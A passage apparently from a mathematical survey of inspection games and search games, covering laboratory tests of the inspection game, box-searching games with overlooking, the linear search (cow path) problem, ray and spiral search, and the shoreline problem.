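|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fine first | 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low fine first | 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
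| High fine first | 25 | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| High fine first | 6 | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

The higher fine reduced inspections, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by much less than predicted. It also reduced theft, which the argument implies it should not affect. An early regression in Rauhut's *Crime and Punishment* (2006) estimated reductions of 21 percentage points in theft and 15 in inspection.

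The thieves responded sensibly to the inspection rates they faced. Under the high fine, theft breaks even at an inspection rate of 20%. The inspectors checked far more often than that, so stealing lost money on average. Under the low fine they checked less often than the break-even rate of 83%, so stealing was profitable. The inspectors adjusted too little. In the first experiment they still made 31–40% of the possible checks under the high fine, although theft had fallen below 50%, the rate at which a check breaks even.

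Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are only partly rational. They simulated players who mix a calculated choice with random noise, and the simulation matched the observed rates when noise made up about half of the mix. Errors of roughly this size are therefore enough to explain the data, but the noise level was chosen to fit, so the match is weak evidence about how the subjects made their decisions. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that the subjects learned only slowly, which leaves open whether play would have moved closer to the prediction in a much longer experiment.

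Experimental evidence also only partly supports the second half of the theory, about the inspector's incentives. Rauhut's *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015) reports an experiment with 200 subjects in which stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as predicted, but also increased inspections, which should have stayed the same. In both tests, people responded to their opponents' payoffs, as the theory requires, but also to their own.

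In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who comply. In their game, standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. Fines can reduce violations in equilibrium only if they change the inspector's payoff, so the study does not test Tsebelis's version. Fines did deter violations in the experiment. The researchers' summary, *Bankers, beware*, casts the players as employers and workers. It reports that joint earnings were 19% higher with fines than with bonuses, although workers earned less with fines than without them.

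Field evidence on whether punishment affects crime is inconclusive. Rauhut and Junker list several studies that found an effect and several that found none. The theory can explain a null result only if inspectors respond to harsher punishment by inspecting less.

### The reply from finite populations

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) assume that players imitate each other instead of calculating their strategies. Citizens and inspectors play the game in random pairs. Occasionally a player compares payoffs with someone in the same role and may copy that person's strategy if it earned more, with a probability that increases with the difference in payoffs.

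In very large populations, the crime rate and the inspection rate cycle. More crime brings more inspection, which reduces crime. Inspection then falls and crime returns. The average crime rate over a cycle is still the inspection cost divided by the reward, so the penalty does not affect it. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the two behaviours on each side, and under pure imitation nobody can copy a behaviour that has disappeared.

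Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with 100,000 runs for each setting, and counted how often crime died out. With a fixed gain from crime, it almost always did when the penalty was either very high or barely above the gain. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between. A very high penalty produces such wide cycles that the crime rate comes close to 100% at its peak and close to zero at its lowest, where chance can remove the last few criminals. With a penalty barely above the gain, the cycles bring the inspectors close to the point where all of them inspect. Once they all do, crime is no longer worthwhile and dies out.

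This restores an effect of the penalty, but only if the model assumes that lost behaviours never return. Suppose everyone obeys the law. If nobody inspects, a citizen who tries crime again will do well, and if all inspectors still inspect, one who stops will save the cost of inspecting. In either case their peers will copy them, and the cycle will restart. The model also predicts that crime eventually either disappears or takes over, whereas the Leipzig subjects shifted by about 20 percentage points and kept mixing.

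Even within the model, the penalty loses its effect when inspectors are very rare. The inspectors then adapt much faster than the citizens, and the outcome depends on whether crime starts above or below the ratio of inspection cost to reward. If it starts above, all the inspectors soon inspect and crime dies out, but if below, they all stop inspecting and every citizen eventually becomes a criminal.

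## Searching boxes one after another, from Bram (1963) to 2025

An inspector can run out of inspections, but a searcher who may look as often as she likes will find the hider sooner or later, and what matters is how long it takes her. In the three-box game every box took equally long to open and she never overlooked a hider. The general game drops both assumptions. A hider puts a target in one of n boxes. Opening box j takes t_j units of time, and if the target is there, the searcher sees it with probability q_j, independently of earlier looks. A failed look therefore need not rule a box out. Both players know all the t_j and q_j, and the payoff is the expected total time until she finds the target. (Games with several hidden targets came much later.)

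Norris (1962), in *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader*, studied both an evader who can move between boxes during the search and one who must stay put. Marcel Neuts published a multistage search game in 1963. In January of that year, Joseph Bram wrote *A 2-Player N-Region Search Game*, a memorandum for the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, in which he assumed that every look takes the same time. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, dates the box game from this memorandum.

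### The best reply to a known hiding strategy

Suppose the searcher knows that the target is in box j with probability p_j. The k-th look in box j then finds it with probability p_j (1 − q_j)^(k−1) q_j. If she has already looked m_j times in each box j without success, she should next open the box with the largest

p_j (1 − q_j)^(m_j) q_j / t_j.

By Bayes' theorem, the current probability that the target is in box j is proportional to p_j (1 − q_j)^(m_j), so the searcher always opens the box with the highest current chance of success per unit of time. David Blackwell found this rule, David Matula reported it in 1964, and W. L. Black derived it independently in 1965.

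Black's proof plots the probability that the searcher has found the target against the time she has spent. Each look moves the graph right by its length, t_j, and up by its probability of success, and straight lines join the points. The expected search time is the sum, over all looks, of the look's length times the probability that the target is still hidden when the look begins. On the graph, each product is the area of a rectangle of width t_j that extends from the graph's height at the start of the look up to 1.

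The line cuts each rectangle into a triangle below it and a larger piece above it. The triangle's area is half the look's length times its probability of success. Every search with a finite expected time opens each possible hiding place again and again, so all such searches contain the same looks, and their triangles have the same total area. Only the area above the line depends on the order, and it is smallest if the steepest segments come first. A segment's slope is the look's probability of success divided by its length, which gives the rule. Later looks in the same box have lower slopes, so the rule never puts the second look in a box before the first.

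If q_j = 1 for every box, the searcher opens the boxes in decreasing order of p_j/t_j, which is also a standard rule for ordering jobs on a machine.

### The equalizing hiding strategy

The hider will not announce his probabilities, but he can choose them so that the rule gives the searcher no reason to start with one box instead of another. This requires p_j q_j / t_j to be the same for every box, and so

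p_j = (t_j/q_j) / Σ(t_i/q_i).

The hider favours boxes that take longer to search and in which the searcher is more likely to overlook him. When all look times are equal, the formula is the solution of the one-look game with n cells.

The strategy is optimal whenever all the detection probabilities are equal. Take q = 1 first, and write T for the sum of the t_j, so that p_j = t_j/T. If the searcher opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, …, n, her expected time is 1/T times the sum of t_i t_j over all pairs with i ≤ j. This sum contains every pair of boxes once and every square t_j² once, so it does not depend on the order. Since T² contains every pair twice and every square once, the expected time is

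(Σ t_j² + T²) / (2T).

The searcher can match this. She imagines the boxes in a circle, starts at box j with probability t_j/T and goes round. With t = (1, 2, 3) she has three possible orders, and her search times depend on where the target is:

| Order | Probability | Target in box 1 | Target in box 2 | Target in box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
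| 3, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | | 25/6 | 25/6 | 25/6 |

The formula also gives (14 + 36)/12 = 25/6, or about 4.17, so this is the value. A searcher who shuffled the boxes uniformly would need 4.5 on average to find a target in box 3. A hider who chose uniformly would be found after 10/3 on average by a searcher who opened the quickest boxes first. Lidbetter credits the first solution for q = 1 to Condon and colleagues, computer scientists who in 2009 were studying the order in which to apply filters.

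If q is less than 1, one failed look in every box multiplies all the p_j by the same factor 1 − q, so the hiding probabilities return to where they started. The search restarts after each failed round. The average number of failed rounds is (1 − q)/q, each costs T, and the successful round takes as long on average as the whole search does when q = 1. The value is therefore

(1 − q)T/q + (Σ t_j² + T²) / (2T).

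For t = (1, 2, 3) and q = 1/2, this is 6 + 25/6, or about 10.2. The searcher draws her starting box as before and keeps going round in the same order until she finds the target.

### Two boxes for which it fails

Lidbetter's example has two boxes with look times of 1, q_1 = 1/2 and q_2 = 15/16. The hider's equalizing strategy is to choose box 1 with probability 15/23 and box 2 with probability 8/23. Four failed looks in box 1 divide the probability that the hider is there and still unfound by 16, and one failed look in box 2 does the same for that box, so the problem resets after five looks. The searcher's best replies consist of blocks of five looks, either 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 or 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, because the two boxes are equally good choices only at the start of a block.

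Each search sequence gives two expected times, one for a target in box 1 and one for a target in box 2, which we can plot as a point in the plane. Mixing two sequences gives a point on the segment between them.

| Sequence | Target in box 1 | Target in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, repeated | 46/15 ≈ 3.07 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, repeated | 38/15 ≈ 2.53 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 |
| 1, then 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, repeated | 34/15 ≈ 2.27 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |

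Both of the searcher's best replies to the hider's equalizing strategy take longer to find a target in box 1 than one in box 2, and so does every mixture of them. A hider facing such a searcher would hide in box 1, so the equalizing strategy cannot be optimal. In the plane, the segment between the first two points does not reach the diagonal, where the two times are equal.

The searcher should use the second sequence in the table with probability 16/19 and the third with probability 3/19, which gives an expected time of 142/57, about 2.491, for either box. The hider should hide in box 1 with probability 15/19. The searcher then does best to look there first, and if that look fails, the probabilities become the equalizing ones, which leave her indifferent between the boxes. If the hider used the equalizing probabilities from the start, she could find him in an expected time of 170/69, about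 2.464, which is about 1% shorter.

In 1991 William Ruckle solved a simpler case, in which she never overlooks a target in box 2. If each look takes time 1, the equalizing strategy lets her open box 2 either first or second. If she opens it second, she finds a target in box 2 at time 2 and a target in box 1 at time 1/q_1 + 1 − q_1 on average. She can balance the two boxes only if this average is at most 2, that is, if q_1 is at least 0.618.

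### Why failed looks matter

Norris had shown that a hider who can change boxes after every failed look should choose again each time, using the equalizing probabilities. The expected search time is then Σ t_j/q_j, which is 3.07 in Lidbetter's example, against 2.49 for a hider who has to stay. The searcher learns nothing from a failed look about where a moving hider will be next. If the hider stays, a failed look improves her later choices, and it is more informative in some boxes than in others. One failed look in box 2 divides the chance that the target is there by 16, whereas a failed look in box 1 only halves it. The hider should therefore avoid box 2 more than the searcher's immediate chance of success there suggests.

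Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook (2021), in *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations*, measure this advantage by −log(1 − q_j)/t_j, which they call the future benefit of box j. In 99% of 5,000 random two-box games, the optimal probability of hiding in the box with the lower future benefit was at least as high as the equalizing probability.

The equalizing strategy can fail even when two boxes are almost identical. Let both look times be 1, with q_1 = 0.40 and q_2 = 0.39. If both probabilities were exactly 0.40, every round would begin with a tie, and the searcher could open the boxes in either order. Here they are tied only at the start. After one failed look in each, box 2 is slightly ahead, and she should open it first in each of the next thirty or so rounds. Even if she opens box 1 first in the opening round, she takes 4.60 on average to find a target there, against 4.52 for one in box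 2. If she opens box 2 first, the gap is wider. With probabilities near 0.6 the strategy remains optimal, because the order in the opening round then matters more than the order in all later rounds together.

This also helps to explain a curious threshold. Roberts and Gittins (1978), in *The search for an intelligent evader*, studied two boxes with equal look times. As Clarkson and colleagues state their theorem, if

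(1 − q_1)^m = (1 − q_2)^(m+1)

for a whole number m, then the equalizing strategy is optimal if and only if m ≤ 12. (Lidbetter's review has q_1 on both sides, a misprint.) The larger m is, the closer the two probabilities are to each other. "Only if" here cannot refer to every single pair. At m = 13 the strategy fails for probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.18 but is still optimal for 0.40 and 0.38, so 12 is the last m at which it is optimal whatever the probabilities.

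Roberts and Gittins found that the solution for the moving hider is a surprisingly good approximation for the one who stays. Gittins and Roberts (1979), in *The search for an intelligent evader concealed...*, went on to games with more than two boxes. Clarkson and colleagues measured how good the approximation is. They drew look times between 1 and 5 and detection probabilities from four ranges, and counted how often the equalizing strategy was exactly optimal:

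| Range of detection probabilities | 2 boxes | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 43.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 29.6% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 64.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 87.0% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

With low detection probabilities the search lasts longer, so information from failed looks matters more and the strategy is rarely optimal, though it stays close to optimal. In the widest range, the hider lost 0.3% of the value on average with two boxes and 0.9% with eight, and in 95% of the games he lost less than 1.8%. A hider who cannot run an algorithm therefore loses little by using the formula.

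### What an optimal search looks like

Von Neumann's minimax theorem does not cover this game, because the searcher can choose among infinitely many sequences. Without it, she might be able to get arbitrarily close to the value but never reach it. Bram proved that she can reach it when look times are equal, by mixing at most n sequences. Clarkson and colleagues proved the same for arbitrary look times and gave a simple description of the sequences.

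Their argument starts from the hider, who must use every box with positive probability. If he never used box j, the searcher's best replies would never open it, so he could hide there and never be found. Because he uses every box, an optimal search must take the same expected time for each, which is why the solution in the example had to lie on the diagonal. Every sequence in the searcher's mixture must also be a best reply to the hider's strategy, and best replies differ only in how they break ties. Clarkson and colleagues showed that she needs only sequences that break every tie by the same order of preference among the boxes. There are at most n! of these, and she never needs to mix more than n.

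The searcher usually has to randomize, although Bram thought it plausible that she usually would not. Ties between her best search sequences occur only for an exceptional set of hiding strategies, and without a tie she has just one best reply. But the hider chooses his probabilities to maximize the expected search time he can guarantee. The graph of that time against his probabilities is made of flat pieces, one for each search sequence, and its highest point normally lies where pieces meet, which gives her a tie.

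In some games the searcher needs no randomness. Clarkson and colleagues give an example with q = (0.4, 0.64) and t = (1, 0.6). Searching the boxes in the repeating order 1, 2, 1 takes 3.0625 on average whichever box holds the target, and the hider may use any probability between 8/11 and 40/49 for box 1. Ruckle found another example for n boxes with q = 1/2 and equal look times. The searcher opens all the boxes in ascending order in the first round and in descending order in every later round. She finds the target in the first round half the time, so every box has the same average place in a round.

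Ruckle's example contradicts a remark in Bram's memorandum that the searcher has no optimal pure strategy when the detection probabilities are equal. With two identical boxes, the remark is correct only if q is more than 1/2. The first round then outweighs all the later rounds together, so the searcher can never make up for having favoured one box in it. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, identify further cases with and without an optimal pure strategy. They see a practical benefit in a pure strategy, since a searcher who has followed a fixed plan will not second-guess an unlucky random draw.

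Lin and Singham (2015), in *Robust search policies against an intelligent evader*, studied a searcher who wants the highest probability of success by a deadline. They found that when all looks take the same time, a single strategy is best for every deadline, but it does not always minimize the expected time. In the example with q = (1/2, 15/16), a searcher with time for only one look should open box 2 with probability 8/23, while one minimizing the expected time always starts with box 1.

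### Computing the solution

The method of Clarkson and colleagues computes upper and lower bounds on the value of the game and tightens them. It first restricts the searcher to a short list of sequences and solves that finite game by linear programming. The solution gives an upper bound, because the searcher might do better with a longer list. It also includes a hiding strategy, and the best-reply rule gives the expected time that this strategy guarantees, which is a lower bound. The method then adds the best reply to the list and repeats the calculation. In Lidbetter's example, the two sequences that are best replies to the equalizing strategy give an upper bound of 2.533, and the equalizing strategy gives a lower bound of 2.464. Adding the sequence that begins with two looks in box 1 brings both bounds to 2.491.

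In all the tests, with up to eight boxes, the bounds came within one part in a million of each other in fewer than 150 rounds. With eight boxes and the widest range of probabilities, the final list had 91 sequences on average, although there are 40,320 possible orders of preference. Clarkson and colleagues proved that the upper bound falls in every round until it reaches the value, but this alone does not guarantee that it gets there. According to Lidbetter, a later algorithm from Clarkson and Lin's *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2024) converges to optimal strategies for both players.

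Lidbetter thinks a general formula for unequal detection probabilities is an unrealistic goal. Exact solutions are possible when the hiding probabilities return to their starting point after a fixed number of looks in each box, as in the examples with two boxes. With three or more boxes, even that case needs more work.

### Boxes in a row

So far the time to open a box has not depended on where the searcher was before. Kikuta (1990), in *A Hide and Seek Game with Traveling Cost*, placed n cells in a straight line, with the searcher starting next to cell 1. Moving to a neighbouring cell costs 1, examining a cell costs c, and she never overlooks the hider. The value is

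n + (n + 1)c/2.

The searcher walks to the far end and back, examining some cells on the way out and the rest on the way back. She follows this plan or its reverse with probability 1/2 each. A cell that comes early in one order comes late in the other, and the two costs of finding a hider there always add up to 2n + (n + 1)c. With three cells and c = 2, for instance, the order 1, 2, 3 costs 3, 6 and 9 for a hider in cells 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the reverse order costs 11, 8 and 5, so the average cost is 7 for every cell.

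The hider prefers distant cells. In this example he chooses the three cells with probabilities 3/15, 4/15 and 8/15. If examining a cell takes no effort (c = 0), he always hides in the last one. As c grows, the three probabilities approach equality, because the walking then hardly matters.

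## Searching a line, several roads and the plane, 1963 to 1980 and after

Kikuta's searcher can walk to the last cell in the row and back, but a line that is infinite in both directions has no end to reach. An object lies somewhere on this line. The searcher starts at a fixed point, the origin, walks at speed 1 and notices the object only when she reaches it. If she keeps going in one direction she may never find it, so she has to keep reversing direction, going farther each time.

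### When the searcher knows the odds

Richard Bellman posed this linear search problem in 1963, and Anatole Beck posed it independently in 1964. Their searcher knows the probability distribution of the object's position, as in Koopman's problem, and wants to find the object in the shortest expected time. Heinonen (2026), in *Asymptotics of solutions to the linear search problem*, notes that no known algorithm computes the optimal path for every distribution, although dynamic programming can approximate it as closely as one likes.

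Beck solved some special cases. If the object is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the searcher should walk to one end and then to the other. If the density falls linearly from a peak at the origin to zero at both ends, the best path has infinitely many turns. This is because the object is so unlikely to be in the last stretch of either side that she always does better to check the other side before finishing.

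Heinonen worked out how the turns spread in the long run when the distribution is symmetric. For a normal distribution, the distances of successive turns from the origin get closer and closer together. If the chance that the object lies farther out than x falls like 1/xᵃ, with a greater than 1, each turn is eventually about r times as far out as the one before, where

rᵃ = a(r + 1) − 1.

This gives r = 2 for a = 3 and r = 2.41 for a = 2, and r approaches 3.59 as a falls towards 1. At a = 1 the object's expected distance is infinite, and there is no optimal path.

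### A limit for the hider

If a hider chooses the object's position, he can make the search as long as he likes by going far enough out, so a game with search time as the payoff has no finite value. Beck and Newman (1970), in *Yet more on the linear search problem*, therefore required the hider's expected distance from the origin to be at most λ. Gal didn't limit the hider but changed the payoff. In *Minimax Solutions for Linear Search Problems* (1974), he treated extensions of the problem as games in which the payoff was the search time divided by the object's distance from the origin. Computer scientists now call the worst case of this ratio the competitive ratio. It compares the distance the searcher travels with the distance she would travel if she knew the object's position.

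The two approaches give equivalent results, according to Gal's review chapter in *Search Theory* (Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues, 2013). One direction is easy to show. If a search takes at most C times the object's distance on average, wherever the object is, then it takes at most Cλ on average against a hider who keeps to Beck and Newman's limit, and the searcher does not need to know λ.

Researchers usually also assume that the object is at least one unit away. Otherwise, if the searcher first walks one unit to the right and the object is a millimetre to the left, the ratio is very large.

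### Doubling

Suppose the searcher turns at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, on alternate sides. She does worst when the object lies just beyond a point where she turned. If it is just past 2ⁿ, she has to walk back, go out to 2ⁿ⁺¹ on the other side and return before she reaches it. She has then walked every leg up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ out and back, and her total distance is

2(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁺¹) + 2ⁿ = 9 · 2ⁿ − 2.

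For example, if the object is just past 8, the searcher walks 70 units, or 8.75 times the distance. The ratio never exceeds 9 but can get arbitrarily close to it.

If each turn is g times as far out as the last, the same sum gives a worst ratio of 1 + 2g²/(g − 1), which is lowest at g = 2. Growth factors of 1.5 and 3 both give a ratio of 10.

No other fixed path does better, even if its turns follow no regular pattern. Let S_k be the sum of the distances of the first k turns, and x_k the distance of the k-th. The searcher reaches an object just past x_k after walking 2S_(k+1) + x_k, so a ratio of C requires

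S_(k+1) ≤ a x_k, with a = (C − 1)/2.

Since x_k = S_k − S_(k−1), dividing by S_k gives a condition on the growth of the sums. If q_k stands for S_(k+1)/S_k, then

q_k ≤ a(1 − 1/q_(k−1)).

If a is less than 4, the right-hand side is smaller than q_(k−1) by at least 2√a − a, because q + a/q is never less than 2√a. So q falls by at least this fixed amount at every turn and eventually drops below 1. That is impossible because the sums can only grow, so a must be at least 4 and C at least 9. For example, a searcher who promises a ratio of 8 has a = 3.5. Her successive values of q are at most 3.5, 2.5, 2.1, 1.83, 1.59, 1.30 and 0.81, so she has to break the promise by her seventh turn.

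She breaks it only if the object may be arbitrarily far away. *Revisiting the Problem of Searching on a Line* (2013) therefore examines what she gains by knowing an upper limit on the distance. For example, the inequalities above show that if she knows the object is between 1 and 69 units away, she can turn at about 3.5, 8.7, 18.3, 33.6, 53.4 and 69, then go back to the other side, and the ratio never rises noticeably above 8.

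Infinitely many paths achieve the ratio 9. A searcher who always goes as far as that ratio allows turns at 4, 12, 32, 80 and so on, much farther out than one who doubles the distance each time. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Jin (2018), in *Best-of-two-worlds analysis of online search*, compared these paths by a further measure and found an aggressive path best. They regard doubling as much more conservative.

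Langetepe and Gans (2025), in *Online Competitive Searching for Rays in the Half-plane*, credit Gal with the first proof that 9 is optimal, whereas Gal credits Beck and Newman in his review.

### A random starting scale

A hider who knows the searcher's path can put the object just past one of her turns. The searcher can prevent this by randomizing her path. She keeps the growth factor g fixed, tosses a coin to choose her first side and draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. She then turns at distances gᵘ, gᵘ⁺¹, gᵘ⁺² and so on, on alternate sides. The first two turns beyond any given distance are on opposite sides, and because of the coin toss, each is equally likely to be on the object's side.

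Suppose the object is at distance d. The first of her turns to lie beyond it on its own side is at distance d·gˢ, where s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The earlier turns were at d·gˢ⁻¹, d·gˢ⁻² and so on, which add up to at most d·gˢ/(g − 1), and she has walked each of these distances twice. The average of gˢ is (g² − 1)/(2 ln g), so her average ratio is at most

1 + (g + 1)/ln g.

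This is lowest at g ≈ 3.591, where it equals 1 + g, or about 4.591. The value of Beck and Newman's game is therefore about 4.6λ.

| Growth factor | Worst ratio for a fixed path | Average ratio with a random start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5.33 |
| 2.5 | 9.33 | 4.82 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.64 |
| 3.59 | 10.95 | 4.59 |
| 4 | 11.67 | 4.61 |

The best average comes with a longer worst case, since an unlucky draw can now make her travel almost 11 times the distance to the target. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (2026) uses the growth factors between 2 and 3.59 to trade the average against the worst case.

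A hiding strategy shows that the searcher cannot get below 4.591. The hider picks a side at random and a distance x of at least 1 with density εx^−(1+ε), where ε is close to 0. Distances are then spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, so she never learns what scale to search on. Because the payoff is divided by the distance, her best reply is the same as in the problem with known odds when a = 1 + ε. Her growth factor approaches 3.59 as ε goes to 0, which is why that number appears in Heinonen's formula.

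### From a whole path to one number

For doubling, a few lines of algebra rule out irregular paths. In *On the Optimality of the Exponential Functions for Some Minimax Problems* (1976), Gal and Daniel Chazan gave a general reason why such paths do not help. They considered games in which one player chooses a positive function and the other a number, and showed that under certain conditions the best function is exponential. In a search with separate turns, the exponential function becomes a geometric sequence, in which each step is a fixed multiple of the last.

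Write F_k for the ratio that the searcher suffers at her k-th turn. The conditions are:

- F_k depends on finitely many steps and changes continuously with them.
- Multiplying all the steps by the same number leaves F_k unchanged.
- If we add two paths step by step, F_k for the sum is no higher than the larger of the two original values.
- Leaving out the first few steps of a path does not raise the ratio at any later turn.

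The worst ratio of any path is then at least as high as that of some geometric sequence, so we only need to find the best growth factor. Removing a path's first steps, rescaling it, or adding together copies changed in these ways never raises the worst ratio, and suitable sums of such copies come closer and closer to a geometric sequence.

On the line, F_k is S_(k+1)/x_k, apart from constants. Rescaling the path does not change this fraction, and leaving out early steps only reduces the sum. Adding two paths gives a fraction (A + B)/(a + b), which lies between A/a and B/b. All the conditions therefore hold, and the minimum of g²/(g − 1) is 4, which gives the ratio of 9.

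A cost d for every turn breaks the scaling condition, because it matters more on a small path than on a large one. *Towards a General Framework for Searching on a Line* (2014) therefore develops another method for such problems. Demaine, Fekete and Gal had already solved the turn-cost problem in 2006. The searcher can guarantee finding the object at a total cost of at most 9 times its distance plus 2d, and no fixed path has a better guarantee. She can achieve this by turning at d/2, 3d/2, 7d/2, 15d/2 and so on. Her walking and turning costs then add up to exactly 9x + 2d for an object just past a turn at distance x.

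### Several roads

Gal's 1974 paper also solved the search of M roads that start from the same point and never end. The searcher visits them in rotation and goes g times as far on each trip as on the last. If the object is just past one of her turning points, she makes M − 1 trips down the other roads before she returns. Her ratio is then 1 + 2gᴹ/(g − 1), which is lowest at g = M/(M − 1), where it equals

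1 + 2Mᴹ/(M − 1)ᴹ⁻¹.

With three roads she increases the length of each trip by half, and the ratio is 1 + 2 · 27/4 = 14.5. Gal showed that no fixed path does better, whatever order it uses. With a random start, the best average ratio is the lowest value of

1 + (2/M)(1 + g + … + gᴹ⁻¹)/ln g.

| Roads | Growth factor, fixed path | Ratio, fixed path | Growth factor, random start | Average ratio, random start |
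|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 3.59 | 4.59 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 2.01 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 19.96 | 1.62 | 10.84 |

For many roads the two ratios grow like 5.4M and 3.09M.

For a long time, the published proofs that the random strategy is optimal for three or more roads covered only searchers who visit the roads in a fixed rotation. Kao, Ma, Sipser and Yin stated in 1998 that other orders cannot do better, but they left the details to a manuscript that never appeared. Ma and Yin supplied the proof in *On the Cyclic Assumption of the Cow-Path Search Algorithm* (2026), reconstructing it from handwritten notes with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.

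The proof uses the hider from the random search of the line, who now picks one of M roads. It improves an arbitrary search step by step. If the searcher goes down one road while another is less explored, she does better to walk the same distance on the less explored road, where new ground is more likely to hold the object. A trip that extends a road by a factor of less than about 2 is not worth making. If a longer trip comes just before a shorter one, she does better to swap their lengths. The resulting search has ever longer trips, each down the least explored road. Because the trips keep getting longer, that is always the road she visited longest ago, so she visits the roads in a fixed rotation.

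### The cow path

Computer scientists rediscovered the problem in the early 1990s as that of a cow walking along a fence in the dark, looking for a gap. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Joseph Culberson and Gregory Rawlins published the ratio of 9 and the formula for M roads in 1993. Gal remarks in his review that they and their colleagues did not know that mathematicians had been working on the problem for more than 20 years. Kao, Reif and Tate introduced the random strategy to computer science in the same year, though Beck and Newman had already found the ratio of 4.6 for the line. *A Nearly Tight Lower Bound for the d-Dimensional Cow-Path Problem* (2022) describes the cow path as one of the simplest algorithmic problems that undergraduates learn.

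A newer question is how the searcher should use a tip that may be wrong. If someone predicts that the object is 100 units to the right, she can scale her doubling path so that one turn falls exactly there. She travels about 200 units on her earlier trips, which turn at 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and reaches the object after 300 units, a ratio of 3. If the tip is wrong, her ratio is still at most 9. But if the object is at 101, she turns just before it and travels about 901 units.

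*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) deals with this by having the searcher go a random distance past the predicted point. If she turns at 110, for example, she reaches an object at 100 after 320 units and one at 101 after 321. The guarantee against bad tips stays the same, and she loses only a little when the tip is exactly right.

Sometimes the tip gives only the side. *Online Search With a Hint* (2020) studied fixed paths with hints, and Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024), in *Search Games with Predictions*, allowed random paths. They found the best possible trade-off between the ratio when the tip is right and the ratio when it may be wrong. The searcher should favour the predicted side by a carefully chosen amount. She cannot choose at random between trusting the tip completely and ignoring it, because trusting it completely means walking one way forever,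 and even a small chance of doing so makes her expected time infinite if the tip is wrong.

Langetepe and Gans extended the cow path problem to a searcher who flies over hilly terrain. She finds an object as soon as she can see it, which amounts to crossing a ray that rises from the object. If all the rays were vertical, height would not help and the problem would be the same as the cow path. For slanted rays, Langetepe and Gans found a path with a ratio below 9.128 and proved that no path has a ratio below 9.063.

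### A spiral for the plane

On a plane the searcher must cover every direction. In Gal's version, she finds a point when the straight line from the origin to her position sweeps over it, like a radar beam. A natural path is the logarithmic spiral, whose distance from the origin is e^(bθ) after she has turned through an angle θ.

Her worst case is again a near miss. If the object is just outside the spiral, she has to make a full turn before the beam reaches it, and her distance from the origin has then grown by a factor of e^(2πb). The length of the spiral up to distance R is R√(1 + 1/b²), so the ratio is

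e^(2πb) √(1 + 1/b²).

The lowest value is about 17.289, at b ≈ 0.155. Each turn then takes her about 2.65 times as far out as the last.

Gal proved in his 1980 book that the spiral is optimal among paths whose angle always increases and which repeat the same pattern from turn to turn. This left out paths that double back or cross themselves. Langetepe (2010) removed the restriction in *On the Optimality of Spiral Search*, showing that the spiral is optimal among all fixed paths. *Searching the Plane in the Segment Visibility Model* (2026) extends the game to two searchers who find a point when it lies on the segment between them. Gal's beam is the special case in which one of them stays at the origin.

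### A straight shore at an unknown distance

In 1956 Bellman asked how someone lost at sea in a fog should swim to reach the shore. If the shore is a straight line at a known distance D, the best path is about 6.397D long. John Isbell described it in 1957. On a clock face of radius D centred on the starting point, the swimmer heads towards 1 o'clock for about 1.15D, which takes her slightly outside the circle. She then turns and swims straight to 2 o'clock, along the line that touches the circle there. She follows the circle round to 9 o'clock and leaves it in a straight line for a final distance D. By then she has met every line that touches the circle.

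This path is no use if she doesn't know D. Baeza-Yates and colleagues proposed a logarithmic spiral that reaches any straight shore after a journey of at most about 13.811 times the shore's distance. The spiral's distance from the start grows by a factor of 3.80 per turn, faster than in the spiral for a point, because a long shore is easier to hit. They conjectured that no path does better. *Searching for a Shoreline* and Gal's 2013 review both describe this as unproved, and Langetepe and Gans still called it a conjecture in December 2025.

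The difficulty is that a swimmer may gain by moving inwards. A straight cut across the spiral is shorter than the arc, and she loses nothing if other parts of her path reach the shores she would have met on the arc. Until 2026, the only lower bound for all paths was Isbell's 6.397. A much better bound, 12.5385, held only for paths that go round in a fixed cyclic order.

In August 2026 Temerev, in *A New Unconditional Lower Bound for Shoreline Search*, raised the lower bound for all paths to 12.5937. He projected the path onto a straight line in every direction. Each projection has to reach both sides of the origin in time, so it is a search of a line and has to zigzag. The searcher's limited speed has to suffice for all these zigzags at once. For a single line, the argument gives a bound of exactly 9.

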